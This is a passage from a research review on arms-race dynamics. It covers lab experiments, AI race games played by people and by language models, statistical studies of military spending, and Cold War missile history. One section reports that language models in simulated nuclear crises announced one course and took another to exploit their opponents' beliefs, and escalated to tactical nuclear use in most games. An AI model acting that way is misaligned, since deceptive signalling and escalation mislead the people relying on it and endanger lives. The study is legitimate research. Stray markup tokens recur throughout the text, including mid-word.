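In 12 of the 29 pairs with visible arsenals and an equal start, both players bought a rocket in every round. Each spent AU$12 and they finished level, which is a clear inflationary dynamic. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead at some point. In nine of these pairs, that player struck as soon as they led by one rocket, and in four more, a player struck later.

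The version with a head start gives the best evidence of anticipation. Nine of the 30 advantaged players struck in the first round, before their rival had done anything they could react to. Eight others struck later, and in five of those pairs the weaker player had bought at least one rocket first. Fear of what the rival would do is a plausible motive for the early strikes, but Abbink and colleagues did not measure fear directly. Three players with visible arsenals struck in the last round, when a weaker rival was no longer a threat, so they had a different motive.

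Hiding the arsenals cut the share of pairs with a strike from 45 to 10 percent. In 16 of the pairs with hidden arsenals, one player was ahead at some point without knowing it, and neither player struck. The result fits the warning in *Racing to the Precipice* that information about capabilities can be dangerous. But secrecy helped here because a player who misjudged the balance would destroy itself. An AI firm that wrongly thinks it is ahead, and speeds up, faces no such penalty. Secrecy didn't save money on average, so players seem to have bought rockets largely as insurance.

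A small lead was more dangerous than a large one. Of the 21 strikes in the version with a head start, 15 came when the players were half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. Letting players trade, by agreeing every round on how to divide AU$7, made strikes much rarer but did not significantly change spending on rockets. Countries or firms that profit from each other may similarly have less reason to attack but still keep arming.

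### Safe or unsafe development

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race much like the one in Han's theoretical model. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. Each pair took the roles of rival companies. In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points for the round:

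| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their points, including the prize. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. Tied players faced the same risk, but a losing player faced none.

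These rules imply the following average earnings for a player in a race of exactly nine rounds.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

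When the maximum risk is 10 percent, two players who always play Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always play Safe, so there is no real dilemma. At 60 or 90 percent, two players who always play Unsafe do much worse than two who always play Safe. Yet a single Unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, even at the highest risk. A player therefore has to guess whether the rival will play Safe in every round.

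Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected that people's taste for risk, which they measured with a choice of gambles before the race, would predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how often they did so.

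They then added the version with a 10 percent maximum, in which players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference was significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that controlled for the players' backgrounds and the history of the race. The groups also differed in nationality. About 69 percent of the players in the added version were South African, compared with 23 percent when the maximum was 60 percent and 43 percent when it was 90 percent.

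The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after these predictions had failed. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was whether the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. In the full model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.83 times as high after an Unsafe move by the rival (coefficient 0.607, 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio about 1.3 to 2.7), for a player whose own last choice was Safe and whose position in the race was average. If such a player otherwise had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe, the chance would be 65 percent after the rival's Unsafe move.

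The next table compares this result across three models. An odds ratio above 1 means that Unsafe choices become more likely.

| Predictor | Full model | Simpler model without interactions | Preregistered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last choice was Unsafe | 1.83 (p = 0.002) | 2.30 (p < 0.001) | 1.33 (p = 0.057) |
| Each step ahead of the rival | 0.74 (p = 0.048) | 1.07 (not significant) | 0.75 (p = 0.064) |

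The association with the rival's last move has the same sign in every model, but it is weaker in the preregistered model, which gives each pair its own baseline. The larger estimates in the other models may partly reflect differences between pairs. If some pairs were more reckless than others throughout, one player's Unsafe moves would tend to follow the other's even if neither was responding.

The finding in the paper's title is less well supported. In the full model, falling behind is associated with more Unsafe choices only when both players have just chosen Safe, and the association is barely significant (p = 0.048). When the player has just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate has the opposite sign. Leaving the player's first-round choice out of the full model raises the p-value to 0.113, and in the simpler models the sign reverses.

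Any effect of falling behind could also be due to the rules. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player with little hope of catching up could choose Unsafe at almost no risk and earn more points every round. That player would look desperate to catch up but would actually have given up on the prize. In a race toward dangerous AI, by contrast, a disaster could also hurt the loser.

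The pattern also doesn't show whether players anticipated their rival's moves or only reacted to them. Someone who copies the rival's last move may be retaliating, or may be using that move to forecast the next one. After the game, players reported whether they had expected their competitor to choose Safe or Unsafe more often, but the regressions don't use these answers. An experiment that paid people for accurate forecasts, made before each round, could distinguish anticipation from reaction.

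### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models.

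GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but reached it differently. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight among people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 chose according to the maximum risk, almost always picking Unsafe when that risk was low and almost never when it was high. People picked Unsafe at nearly the same rate whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. People also differed from one another far more than copies of most models did.

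Pham and colleagues checked whether a model could follow the game before interpreting such choices. Their main check covered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven in the comparison. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules and 100 percent of questions about the points for a single round. But it correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and expected earnings only 17 percent of the time. Giving it verified arithmetic raised its overall accuracy from 52 to 76 percent. Larger models may well do better, but this check did not include them.

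Qwen's choices also depended on arbitrary labels. Pham and colleagues replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, and told the model different stories about the same game. Six of the stories changed its behavior compared with an abstract description when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. The model had failed the related comprehension test, so these differences are weak evidence about strategy.

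Instructions about personality had an even larger effect. Telling a model to play a risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher can produce a reckless race or a careful one by changing a sentence in the prompt, so an average rate of Unsafe choices is hard to interpret without the exact prompt and doesn't measure how safe the model is in general.

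### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

Most of these games record only what players do, so researchers have to guess what the players expected. In a 2026 study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had models write down their expectations. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match.

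The models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed and how they would respond, which is at least second-order anticipation. They also tried to exploit those beliefs by signaling one thing and doing another. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but went further than it had announced once they rose. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and escalated sharply in games with one. An opponent that predicted either model's actions from its earlier conduct could therefore be badly wrong when the stakes rose or a deadline applied.

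More sophisticated forecasting did not make the crises calmer. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent fully or surrender. Models responded to threats more often by escalating than by complying, and when both sides found each other's threats credible, the conflict sped up. However, the models had only the information in the scenario, and no one would die if they were wrong. The written forecasts also do not prove that forecasting caused the decisions. Earlier research cited by Pham and colleagues found that a model can predict an opponent's pattern without immediately acting on the prediction, and that it plays better when asked to predict first. Payne's procedure may therefore have made the models more strategic.

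In an older study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight imaginary nations. All five models showed some escalation, including arms races, that was hard to predict. The models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

### Role-playing an AI race

In the game *Intelligence Rising*, teams of people play the governments and companies in an AI race. They decide over several simulated years what to develop, whom to work with and how much to spend on safety, and facilitators determine the consequences. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2025) describes 43 of these games, played over four years.

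Races for advanced AI repeatedly destabilized the simulated world. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity was important because a team could lose its advantage to theft. The interests of companies and their governments also often diverged. Small laboratory games leave out most of these factors.

These exercises are realistic but lack experimental control. The facilitators drew on their experience of running the games and had no matched set for comparison in which, for example, no player knew how far the others had come. They also decide how quickly the technology advances and what happens when it fails, so a disaster in the exercise partly reflects their assumptions. The exercises are better for revealing overlooked options, such as stealing a rival's model, than for estimating how often real governments would use them.

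### Students, models and cabinets

An experiment can show that a mechanism can operate under minimal conditions. The students who bought rockets had no history of hostility, no arms industry lobbying them and nothing to gain from a strike, yet many still armed to the limit. Real rivals have more reasons to escalate, but they also have ways to avoid it that the students lacked. A government can call its rival, ask for inspections, wait for better intelligence or change its mind after months of argument. The share of pairs with a strike, 45 percent, is therefore not an estimate of the risk of war.

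Boards and cabinets also decide as groups, and groups do not consistently reason better than individuals. Teams of two bid less than individuals in the dollar auction. In a different auction discussed by Morone and colleagues, teams of three overpaid more often than individuals and earned less. In another experiment, three-person groups did better than individuals on an easy version of a bidding task and worse on a hard one. When group members disagreed, they usually settled on the middle proposal, which is good only if most members understand the problem. Whether a board would calm a race could therefore depend on how many of its members understand the rival's position, and few may do so when the technology is new.

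Money already spent can affect leaders as it affects bidders. Morone and colleagues give the example of the supersonic airliner Concorde, whose backers kept funding it at a loss because they had already invested so much. Unlike students in a one-hour session, the backers of a failing project may also have careers that depend on never admitting the mistake.

How closely language models resemble people may matter less than how people use the models. If an official asks a model what a rival will do next, the model's tendencies can influence a real decision even if they are nothing like a human leader's. A test of this influence would compare what officials and their advisers decide on the same case with and without a model's forecast, which none of these experiments did.

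## Statistical studies of how states arm

Researchers have used military budgets, some of them two centuries old, to study whether rivals respond to each other's spending and whether arms races lead to war. These budgets record decisions with far more at stake than those in laboratory experiments, where students who buy rockets risk a few dollars.

### Estimating a reaction function

A reaction function gives the amount a country spends for each level of its rival's spending. To estimate one, researchers turn Richardson's equation into a yearly version:

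A's spending this year = constant + r × A's spending last year + s × B's spending last year + error

A regression finds the values of the constant, r and s that best fit A's actual budgets. If s is reliably above zero, A appears to react to B. Researchers then repeat the regression for B's budgets.

Suppose r is 0.8 and s is 0.1. If B permanently raises its budget by 10 units, A adds 1 unit the next year, 0.8 the year after, then 0.64, and so on, eventually ending up 5 units higher. The matching ratio is therefore s/(1 − r), or 0.5. If r were 0.9, the ratio would be 1. An estimate of r from 40 yearly budgets can easily be off by 0.1, so even a well-fitting equation may not be enough to tell whether a race would settle.

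The researcher also has to choose what to measure (dollars, share of national income or number of warheads), which exchange rate to use, how long a delay to allow and whether to control for economic growth. Smith warns that the results are sensitive to these choices. If a test fails, either the theory or one of these choices may be wrong. A researcher who keeps trying new combinations can eventually find one that confirms what they already believed.

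*The econometrics of arms races* (Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou, 2000) discusses how to handle budgets that drift over time, for example because of economic growth. One method is to test for cointegration, a stable long-run relationship between two such series.

### The missing reaction in the Cold War

Kinsella and Chung (1998) note that careful studies found no correlation between U.S. and Soviet military budgets over forty years of bitter rivalry, and ask whether the arms race was a myth. The two countries had seemed the obvious place to find a reaction function, but Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, call the evidence on them ambiguous, because it depends on how researchers set up the equations.

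The best predictor of a country's military budget is usually its own budget from the year before. A common explanation is bureaucratic momentum, in which officials adjust last year's figure slightly while the armed services and their suppliers defend existing programs. This fits Senghaas's view that arms races come from inside each country. But threats also persist from year to year, so even a government that watches its rival closely will spend about the same as last year if it expects about the same from that rival.

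Another problem is that Soviet military budgets were secret, so researchers rely on Western estimates, which analysts later revised. American officials could react only to the estimates they had at the time.

### When good forecasts hide the reaction

*Sophisticated Reaction in the U.S.-Soviet Arms Race* (Williams and McGinnis, 1988) offered a different solution to the puzzle. It applied the economic concept of rational expectations, which are forecasts that use all available information and are not systematically wrong. If American officials forecast Soviet spending this well, they learn nothing new from last year's Soviet budget, because they already allowed for it. They change their plans only when something surprises them.

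The yearly rule from the section on Richardson illustrates the argument. Each side spends 100 units on its own needs plus half of what it expects the other to spend, so both settle at 200. Suppose A's own needs then rise from 100 to 130, perhaps because of a new commitment abroad, and both sides learn of this before they set their budgets.

| Year | Reacting: A | Reacting: B | Anticipating: A | Anticipating: B |
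|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 230 | 200 | 240 | 220 |
| 2 | 230 | 215 | 240 | 220 |
| 3 | 237.5 | 215 | 240 | 220 |
| 4 | 237.5 | 218.8 | 240 | 220 |

If two rival states only react to each other, one state's military budget follows the other's with a delay, which a regression can detect. If they anticipate each other, both budgets jump in the same year and then stay level.

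Suppose that each side's needs change unpredictably every year, independently of the other's and by similar amounts. If both sides anticipate each other, their budget changes in the same year have a correlation of 0.8. But a researcher who estimated the equation above would find that r is 1 and s is 0, which looks like bureaucratic momentum with no reaction, even though the true matching ratio is 0.5.

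Williams and McGinnis (1988) reported evidence of rational expectations in American and Soviet military spending. McGinnis and Williams (1989), in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry*, then tested a broader version with a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from the past values of all of them. The variables were American and Soviet military spending, diplomatic hostility and US national product. Researchers treat whatever the equations fail to predict as a surprise, and can trace how it affects the other variables in later years.

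The results supported the hypothesis that each superpower behaved roughly like a single rational actor with rational expectations about the other. After a surprise, spending on both sides rose and fell in cycles, which were shorter in the United States. In the simple example, the adjustment ends within a year, so something else, such as slow budgeting or procurement, would have to explain the cycles.

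McGinnis and Williams describe participants in domestic policy debates using expected threats and economic costs to persuade each other, rather than assuming that one person in each capital makes the forecasts. A grant summary listed by Grantome describes these "sophisticated reactions" within each state as the main source of the rivalry's stability. On this view, a forecast of Soviet spending can affect American spending through a budget fight in Washington, so evidence of domestic politics does not rule out a race.

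However, a common cause can produce the same pattern. Suppose the matching ratio is zero, so neither side responds to the other's spending, but both respond to the same events, such as a war elsewhere, a new weapon technology or the rise of a third power. If these shared shocks have four times the variance of the shocks that affect each side alone, the correlation between the two budgets' changes in the same year is again 0.8. Past changes in one budget again do not help to predict the other. Caruso and Xiang's *War, Stalemate, and Military Spending* describes a 1992 study in which Williams and McGinnis found that "a shared dynamic structure" raised both superpowers' budgets, but either matching or shared shocks could produce such a structure.

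Williams and McGinnis therefore showed that the absence of delayed reactions is not good evidence against a race, though it is not evidence for one either. The theory predicts that the most attentive rivals will leave the least trace of a reaction, so the theory is hard to refute with the same budget data.

### India and Pakistan, Greece and Turkey

Studies of regional rivals have produced some clearer results. The review *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (Dunne and Smith, 2007) found limited evidence overall for stable Richardson-type equations, with India and Pakistan the main exception. Their military spending in constant dollars fitted an action-reaction process from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down afterwards, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. Dunne and colleagues also treat the pair as a rare case in which studies consistently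 find an arms race.

*Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) also supports a long-run link. In an asymmetric relationship, spending returns to its usual pattern at a speed that depends on whether it has risen above or fallen below that pattern, which a single matching ratio would not capture. The break after 1997 is a further warning that an equation can fail when the weapons change, even after working for 35 years.

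The evidence on Greece and Turkey is more mixed. Caruso and Xiang cite a study by Kollias and Paleologou, which concluded that rivalry led to an arms race between the two countries from 1950 to 1999. But Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou describe a review by Jurgen Brauer that found only signs of a race from 1960 to the mid-1980s, and signs that Greece was reacting to Turkey. Brauer judged that this kind of research had reached diminishing returns. If Greece reacted to Turkey but Turkey did not react to Greece, Richardson's product kl would be zero, and the two countries could not have driven each other's spending up without limit.

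Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, and the next year Greece's arms imports rose by 118 percent and Turkey's by 39 percent, according to the World Bank figures that Caruso and Xiang use. Each country may have been responding to the other's imports, but the Cyprus crisis was an obvious shared shock that gave both a reason to rearm whatever the other imported.

Studies of many countries avoid relying on one pair of rivals. Caruso and Xiang report that Goldsmith (2003), using data on all states from 1886 to 1989, found higher military spending among countries in enduring rivalries. But a country may spend more because it has a dangerous neighbor, so this finding doesn't show that rivals adjust their budgets in response to each other's.

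### Do arms races lead to war?

In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) examined serious disputes between major powers. He fitted curves to each power's military spending and combined the two sides' growth rates into an index of how intense the arms race was. War followed 82 percent of disputes between powers in an arms race, compared with 4 percent of other disputes.

Critics objected that Wallace never published the data behind the index and that a rapid build-up by only one side could produce a high score. Wallace had also split the world wars into pairs of countries, so two large wars supplied most of the evidence. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, tried to replicate the result with disputes from 1816 to 1970. Diehl required both sides to have raised their spending by an average of at least 8 percent a year over the previous three years. Most of the difference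 Wallace had found disappeared.

*Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) tested several definitions of an arms race on several sets of disputes. Every test found a positive and significant link with war, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. The table includes the test that applied Diehl's definition to a much larger set of major-power disputes.

| Study | Disputes | War after a race | War without a race |
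|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data on strategic rivals | 2,324 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

The last row covers confrontations between pairs of states that saw each other as rivals. Here a race means that both sides had begun a build-up before the confrontation and were still continuing it, and a war means that at least 1,000 people died in fighting between the two. Each pair in a large war counts as a separate war, so the 200 wars are not independent events.

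In the table, the rate of war without a race stays between 4 and 12 percent, while the rate after a race ranges from 21 to 82 percent. The second rate depends more on how a race is defined, because races are rare and reclassifying a few disputes can change it a lot. Diehl found only 13 races. If two more of them had ended in war, the rate would have been 38 percent and the difference from other disputes would have been statistically significant. Diehl's result is therefore weak evidence that races are harmless. Sample's estimate for the same definition is similar, at 26 percent compared with Diehl's 23, but it is based on more cases, which makes it much more certain that the rate is higher than in other disputes.

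The results also depend on how long a study allows for a war to begin. Sample found that many of the races both Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that went to war within five years. A longer period could change the results again. Benmelech and Monteiro examine the idea that military investment raises tension in the short run but reduces conflict in the long run. If that is correct, studies that stop after a few years overstate the danger of arming.

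Later work narrowed the finding. *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) extended the tests to minor states, since nobody had shown that major powers were typical. Nioutsikos and colleagues summarize this line of research as showing that build-ups between major powers are associated with war only before 1945, and that build-ups between a major and a minor power are unlikely to be associated with war at all. Nuclear weapons may explain the change after 1945, although much else about relations between major powers changed then too.

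These figures don't prove that races cause wars. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl 1998), a reply to Sample, called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if, for example, a border dispute made both a race and a war more likely. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* finds that races are most likely when the stakes are important and uncertainty is high, as in territorial rivalries or soon after a new leader takes office. War may also be more likely under these conditions, even if neither state builds weapons. Governments also arm when they expect a war, so the prospect of war can cause a race.

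Even in Sample's data, about three-quarters of the disputes with an arms race did not lead to war, and more than half of the wars began without a race. But war is more common after a race in every row of the table, so these studies do not support the old advice to prepare for war if you want peace.

### Anticipation, reaction and shared shocks

The order in which two countries change their spending doesn't reliably show who responded to whom. If A cuts its budget in January and B responds in June, yearly figures can show both changes in the same year, as if B had anticipated A. If B anticipates A but takes three years to turn orders into payments, B will seem to react late. And if B learns of A's plan for a large fleet and starts buying cheaper defenses at once, B's spending may rise first. In a regression, A could then appear to be reacting to B.

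Military budgets can miss much of a rivalry, as they do for Greece and the Ottoman Empire. After losing to the Greek navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman government arranged to buy two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time. Greece ordered ships too, but they would arrive later. According to Nioutsikos and colleagues, the Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, and a senior officer, Ioannis Metaxas, therefore began to explore a preventive war. Britain seized the Ottoman ships when the First World War began, and the preventive war never happened. Spending data might include the Greek orders, but not the fact that Greek leaders were considering an attack before the naval balance changed. Some statistical studies find no mutual build-up at any point in the two countries' history.

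Nioutsikos and colleagues suggest using budgets to find periods when both sides' spending grew faster than usual for that stage of their rivalry and then looking for evidence of motives in those periods. This filters out some shared trends, but it would still select periods when a sudden shock, such as the Cyprus crisis, raised both sides' spending.

A better test would use an event that affects only one side's budget directly. Suppose A exports oil and B does not, and a rise in the oil price lets A spend more on its forces. If B's military budget then rises too, a shared threat is a less likely explanation. If B's budget rises after the oil price but before A's budget, B probably forecast A's increase. But few rivalries provide enough such events for a statistical estimate.

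## Three historical races reconstructed from records

Estimates, memoranda and speeches from the time sometimes show whether a government acted on a forecast of what its rival would do, which regressions on superpower spending could not establish. For the Cold War, though, far more American records are open than Soviet ones, so historians often have to infer what Soviet leaders expected.

### The missile gap, 1957–61

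In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then had to forecast how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would deploy. The table combines figures from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* and the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*.

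| Source and date of forecast | Soviet ICBMs expected |
|---|---|
| CIA, late 1957 | 100 by 1960 |
| Air Force intelligence, late 1957 | 500 by 1960 |
| National estimate, August 1958 | Capability for 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| CIA, early 1960 | 36 by the end of 1960, 100 by mid-1961 |
| **Actually deployed** | **2 by the end of 1960** |

The United States had its first operational ICBM in September 1959 and never had fewer than the Soviet Union during these years.

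Many of the forecasts described what Soviet factories could produce rather than what Soviet leaders intended to build. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress in January 1960 that the latest estimate was the first to predict what the Soviet Union would probably do. Until then, politicians and journalists had compared a possible Soviet force with a planned American one. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* also attributes the faulty forecasts to Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence collection, biased analysis and deception.

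The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power. The first Soviet ICBM, the R-7, was impractical as a weapon. Khrushchev later admitted that it had been "only a symbolic counterthreat", according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

High forecasts also suited some Americans. The Air Force, whose estimates stayed above the CIA's, stood to gain larger budgets, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. In 1968 the CIA's *Talking Paper on Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* conceded that the agency's estimates had been far too high. It denied that they had caused the crisis, on the grounds that the agency had neither published them nor compared them with American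 plans. The CIA had an interest in defending itself, but others did make the public comparisons.

After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programs at once, according to Bird and Bird. The journalist Joseph Alsop, who coined the phrase "missile gap", thought that President Eisenhower had still done far too little. In a comment published alongside the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's article *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974), Alsop recalled that about 30 percent of the intelligence community still feared a gap in October 1960. He therefore compared doing nothing to playing Russian roulette with three of ten chambers loaded.

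The stag hunt in which falling behind is disastrous supports part of this argument. But the 30 percent was a share of analysts, not the probability of a Soviet lead. Alsop also compared missile spending to fire insurance, but insurance doesn't make a fire more likely, while new missiles can give a rival a reason to build its own.

Photographs from U-2 aircraft had shown no large deployment, but the flights covered only part of the country. According to a CIA study (1975), spies, intercepted communications and photography closed the information gap in late 1961. According to another article in Weapons and Warfare, satellite photographs and reports from the Soviet officer Oleg Penkovsky had little effect on estimates at first because they conflicted so sharply with earlier expectations.

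The American build-up continued after the correction. The United States had 934 ICBMs in 1966 and planned to have 1,054 in 1968. In his 1967 speech, McNamara said that with more accurate information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal.

McNamara also thought the later Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. Soviet ICBMs increased from about 340 in October 1966 to 720 a year later. The Soviet Union put many of them in hardened, widely spaced silos, which suggests that it feared an American first strike. But Wohlstetter suggested that Soviet leaders may have built more because they expected the United States not to match them. The missile counts fit either motive. Much like the exaggerated announcement in the data-center example, Khrushchev's bluff seems to have encouraged a stronger rival to build while the Soviet Union was still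 behind.

### Missile defense and multiple warheads, 1964–72

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is designed to destroy incoming warheads. An attacker can overwhelm it by fitting each missile with several warheads that can hit separate targets. These warheads are called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs).

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building an ABM system around Moscow and a second system, which the Americans called Tallinn, across the northwest of the country. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, a late-1966 paper on missile defense, described a dispute among intelligence analysts about Tallinn's purpose. Its radars and layout suggested a defense against high-flying aircraft. But the American B-52 could fly low, where Tallinn would be ineffective, so some analysts suspected that Tallinn was meant to shoot down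 missiles.

Before the dispute ended, McNamara advised planning on the assumption that the Soviet Union would have some kind of ABM system around its major cities by the early 1970s. The United States accelerated the Poseidon submarine missile, planned to put three warheads on each new Minuteman III, and developed decoys and other devices to help warheads get through.

Lead times were a large part of the reason. Even on the accelerated schedule, Poseidon would not be ready until the summer of 1970. In a second *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, on strategic forces for 1968–72, McNamara warned that the United States might not see a Soviet MIRV program until about three years before large-scale deployment. He wanted to prepare for a worst case that combined accurate Soviet MIRVs with about 4,300 reliable interceptors by fiscal 1972, which he called "unlikely,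 but possible".

Paul Nitze, a former defense official, recalled in a reply to Wohlstetter that American estimates of the Soviet missile defense had once reached 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974, however, the Soviet Union had deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones with an identifiable role in missile defense.

Nitze and two other respondents, Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, disagreed about why the forecast failed. Halperin and Stone wrote that by about 1969 nearly all intelligence analysts accepted that Tallinn had no ABM capability, so the United States had built MIRVs against a defense that did not exist. Nitze thought the Soviet Union had originally intended some of its interceptors to stop missiles as well as aircraft, but gave up on stopping missiles because American MIRVs would overwhelm the interceptors. If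 Nitze was right, the forecast failed partly because the United States acted on it. American estimates cannot settle the disagreement. That would require Soviet planning records from before and after Moscow learned of the MIRV program.

### Anticipating the Soviet answer

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an American ABM system too. They cited Tallinn as evidence of hostile intent, according to the U.S. State Department's summary of the documents. McNamara opposed a heavy defense against the Soviet Union because he expected the Soviets to add missiles in response. In his memorandum on missile defense, he calculated how many Americans would die if the Soviet Union struck first in 1976.

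| American defense | Investment cost | Deaths if the Soviet Union does not respond | Deaths if it adds mobile missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond approved programs | – | 100 million | – |
| Local defense of 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 90 million |
| Local defense of 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 75 million |

Both systems also included a thinner defense of the whole country. The Soviet response in the last column is 200 extra missiles against the smaller system and 650 against the larger one. Its cost depended on how much damage Soviet leaders thought they needed to threaten. They would have to spend about a dollar for every dollar the United States spent if they considered 44 million American deaths enough to deter an attack, but only 25 cents if they considered 22 million enough.

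McNamara advised against building the American defense because he expected Soviet planners to judge how well it would work and respond before it was complete. This is a case of reflexive anticipation leading to restraint. The United States never built the heavy system, so his forecast was not tested. By his own figures, the larger system would have saved 25 million lives even after a Soviet response, but he did not consider this a meaningful reduction in deaths.

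Johnson and McNamara made the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. A photo caption from the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" by McNamara's talk, and *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, a reference article, reports that Johnson failed to convince him. The two sides could disagree about whether a defense was threatening even when both could see the same weapons.

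In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), given in San Francisco on September 18, McNamara said that the United States had to assume a "worst plausible case" and be able to destroy an attacker's society even after absorbing a surprise attack. The University of Toronto's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release* (1967), an archive page on the speech, quotes his description of a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon", in which a heavy American defense would lead the Soviet Union to add offensive weapons. Much of what he called action and reaction was each side anticipating the other's moves.

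In the same speech, McNamara announced a lighter ABM system to defend against China. This decision also relied on a forecast that proved too high. Halperin and Stone pointed out that McNamara had told Congress early in 1967 that China might test a long-range missile or launch a satellite that year. They dated the first missile test to 1973, and by 1974 the Pentagon was predicting only 20 to 30 Chinese ICBMs by the end of the decade.

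The ABM Treaty of May 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors per site. Neither side had to plan for the other having a nationwide defense in the near future. Such a defense would need large radars and many launch sites, which satellites could detect long before it was ready. Wohlstetter, though skeptical of arms-race theories, accepted that the accompanying agreements would have been impossible without precise surveillance of this kind.

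The treaty came too late to stop MIRVs, which the United States had begun to deploy in 1970. A companion agreement capped missile launchers for five years but not the number of warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union was testing MIRVs by 1974. Both sides had largely removed the original reason for multiple warheads, but by then each could point to the other's warheads as a reason to keep its own.

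### Wohlstetter's objection

In *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) challenged the belief that American planners always exaggerated the Soviet threat and then overreacted to it. He compared 51 long-range forecasts from the defense secretaries' annual statements to Congress with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the dates they covered.

| | ICBMs | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Medium bombers |
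|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Middle of range too high | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Top of range too high | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Average midpoint as a share of actual deployment | 67% | 74% | 91% | 77% |

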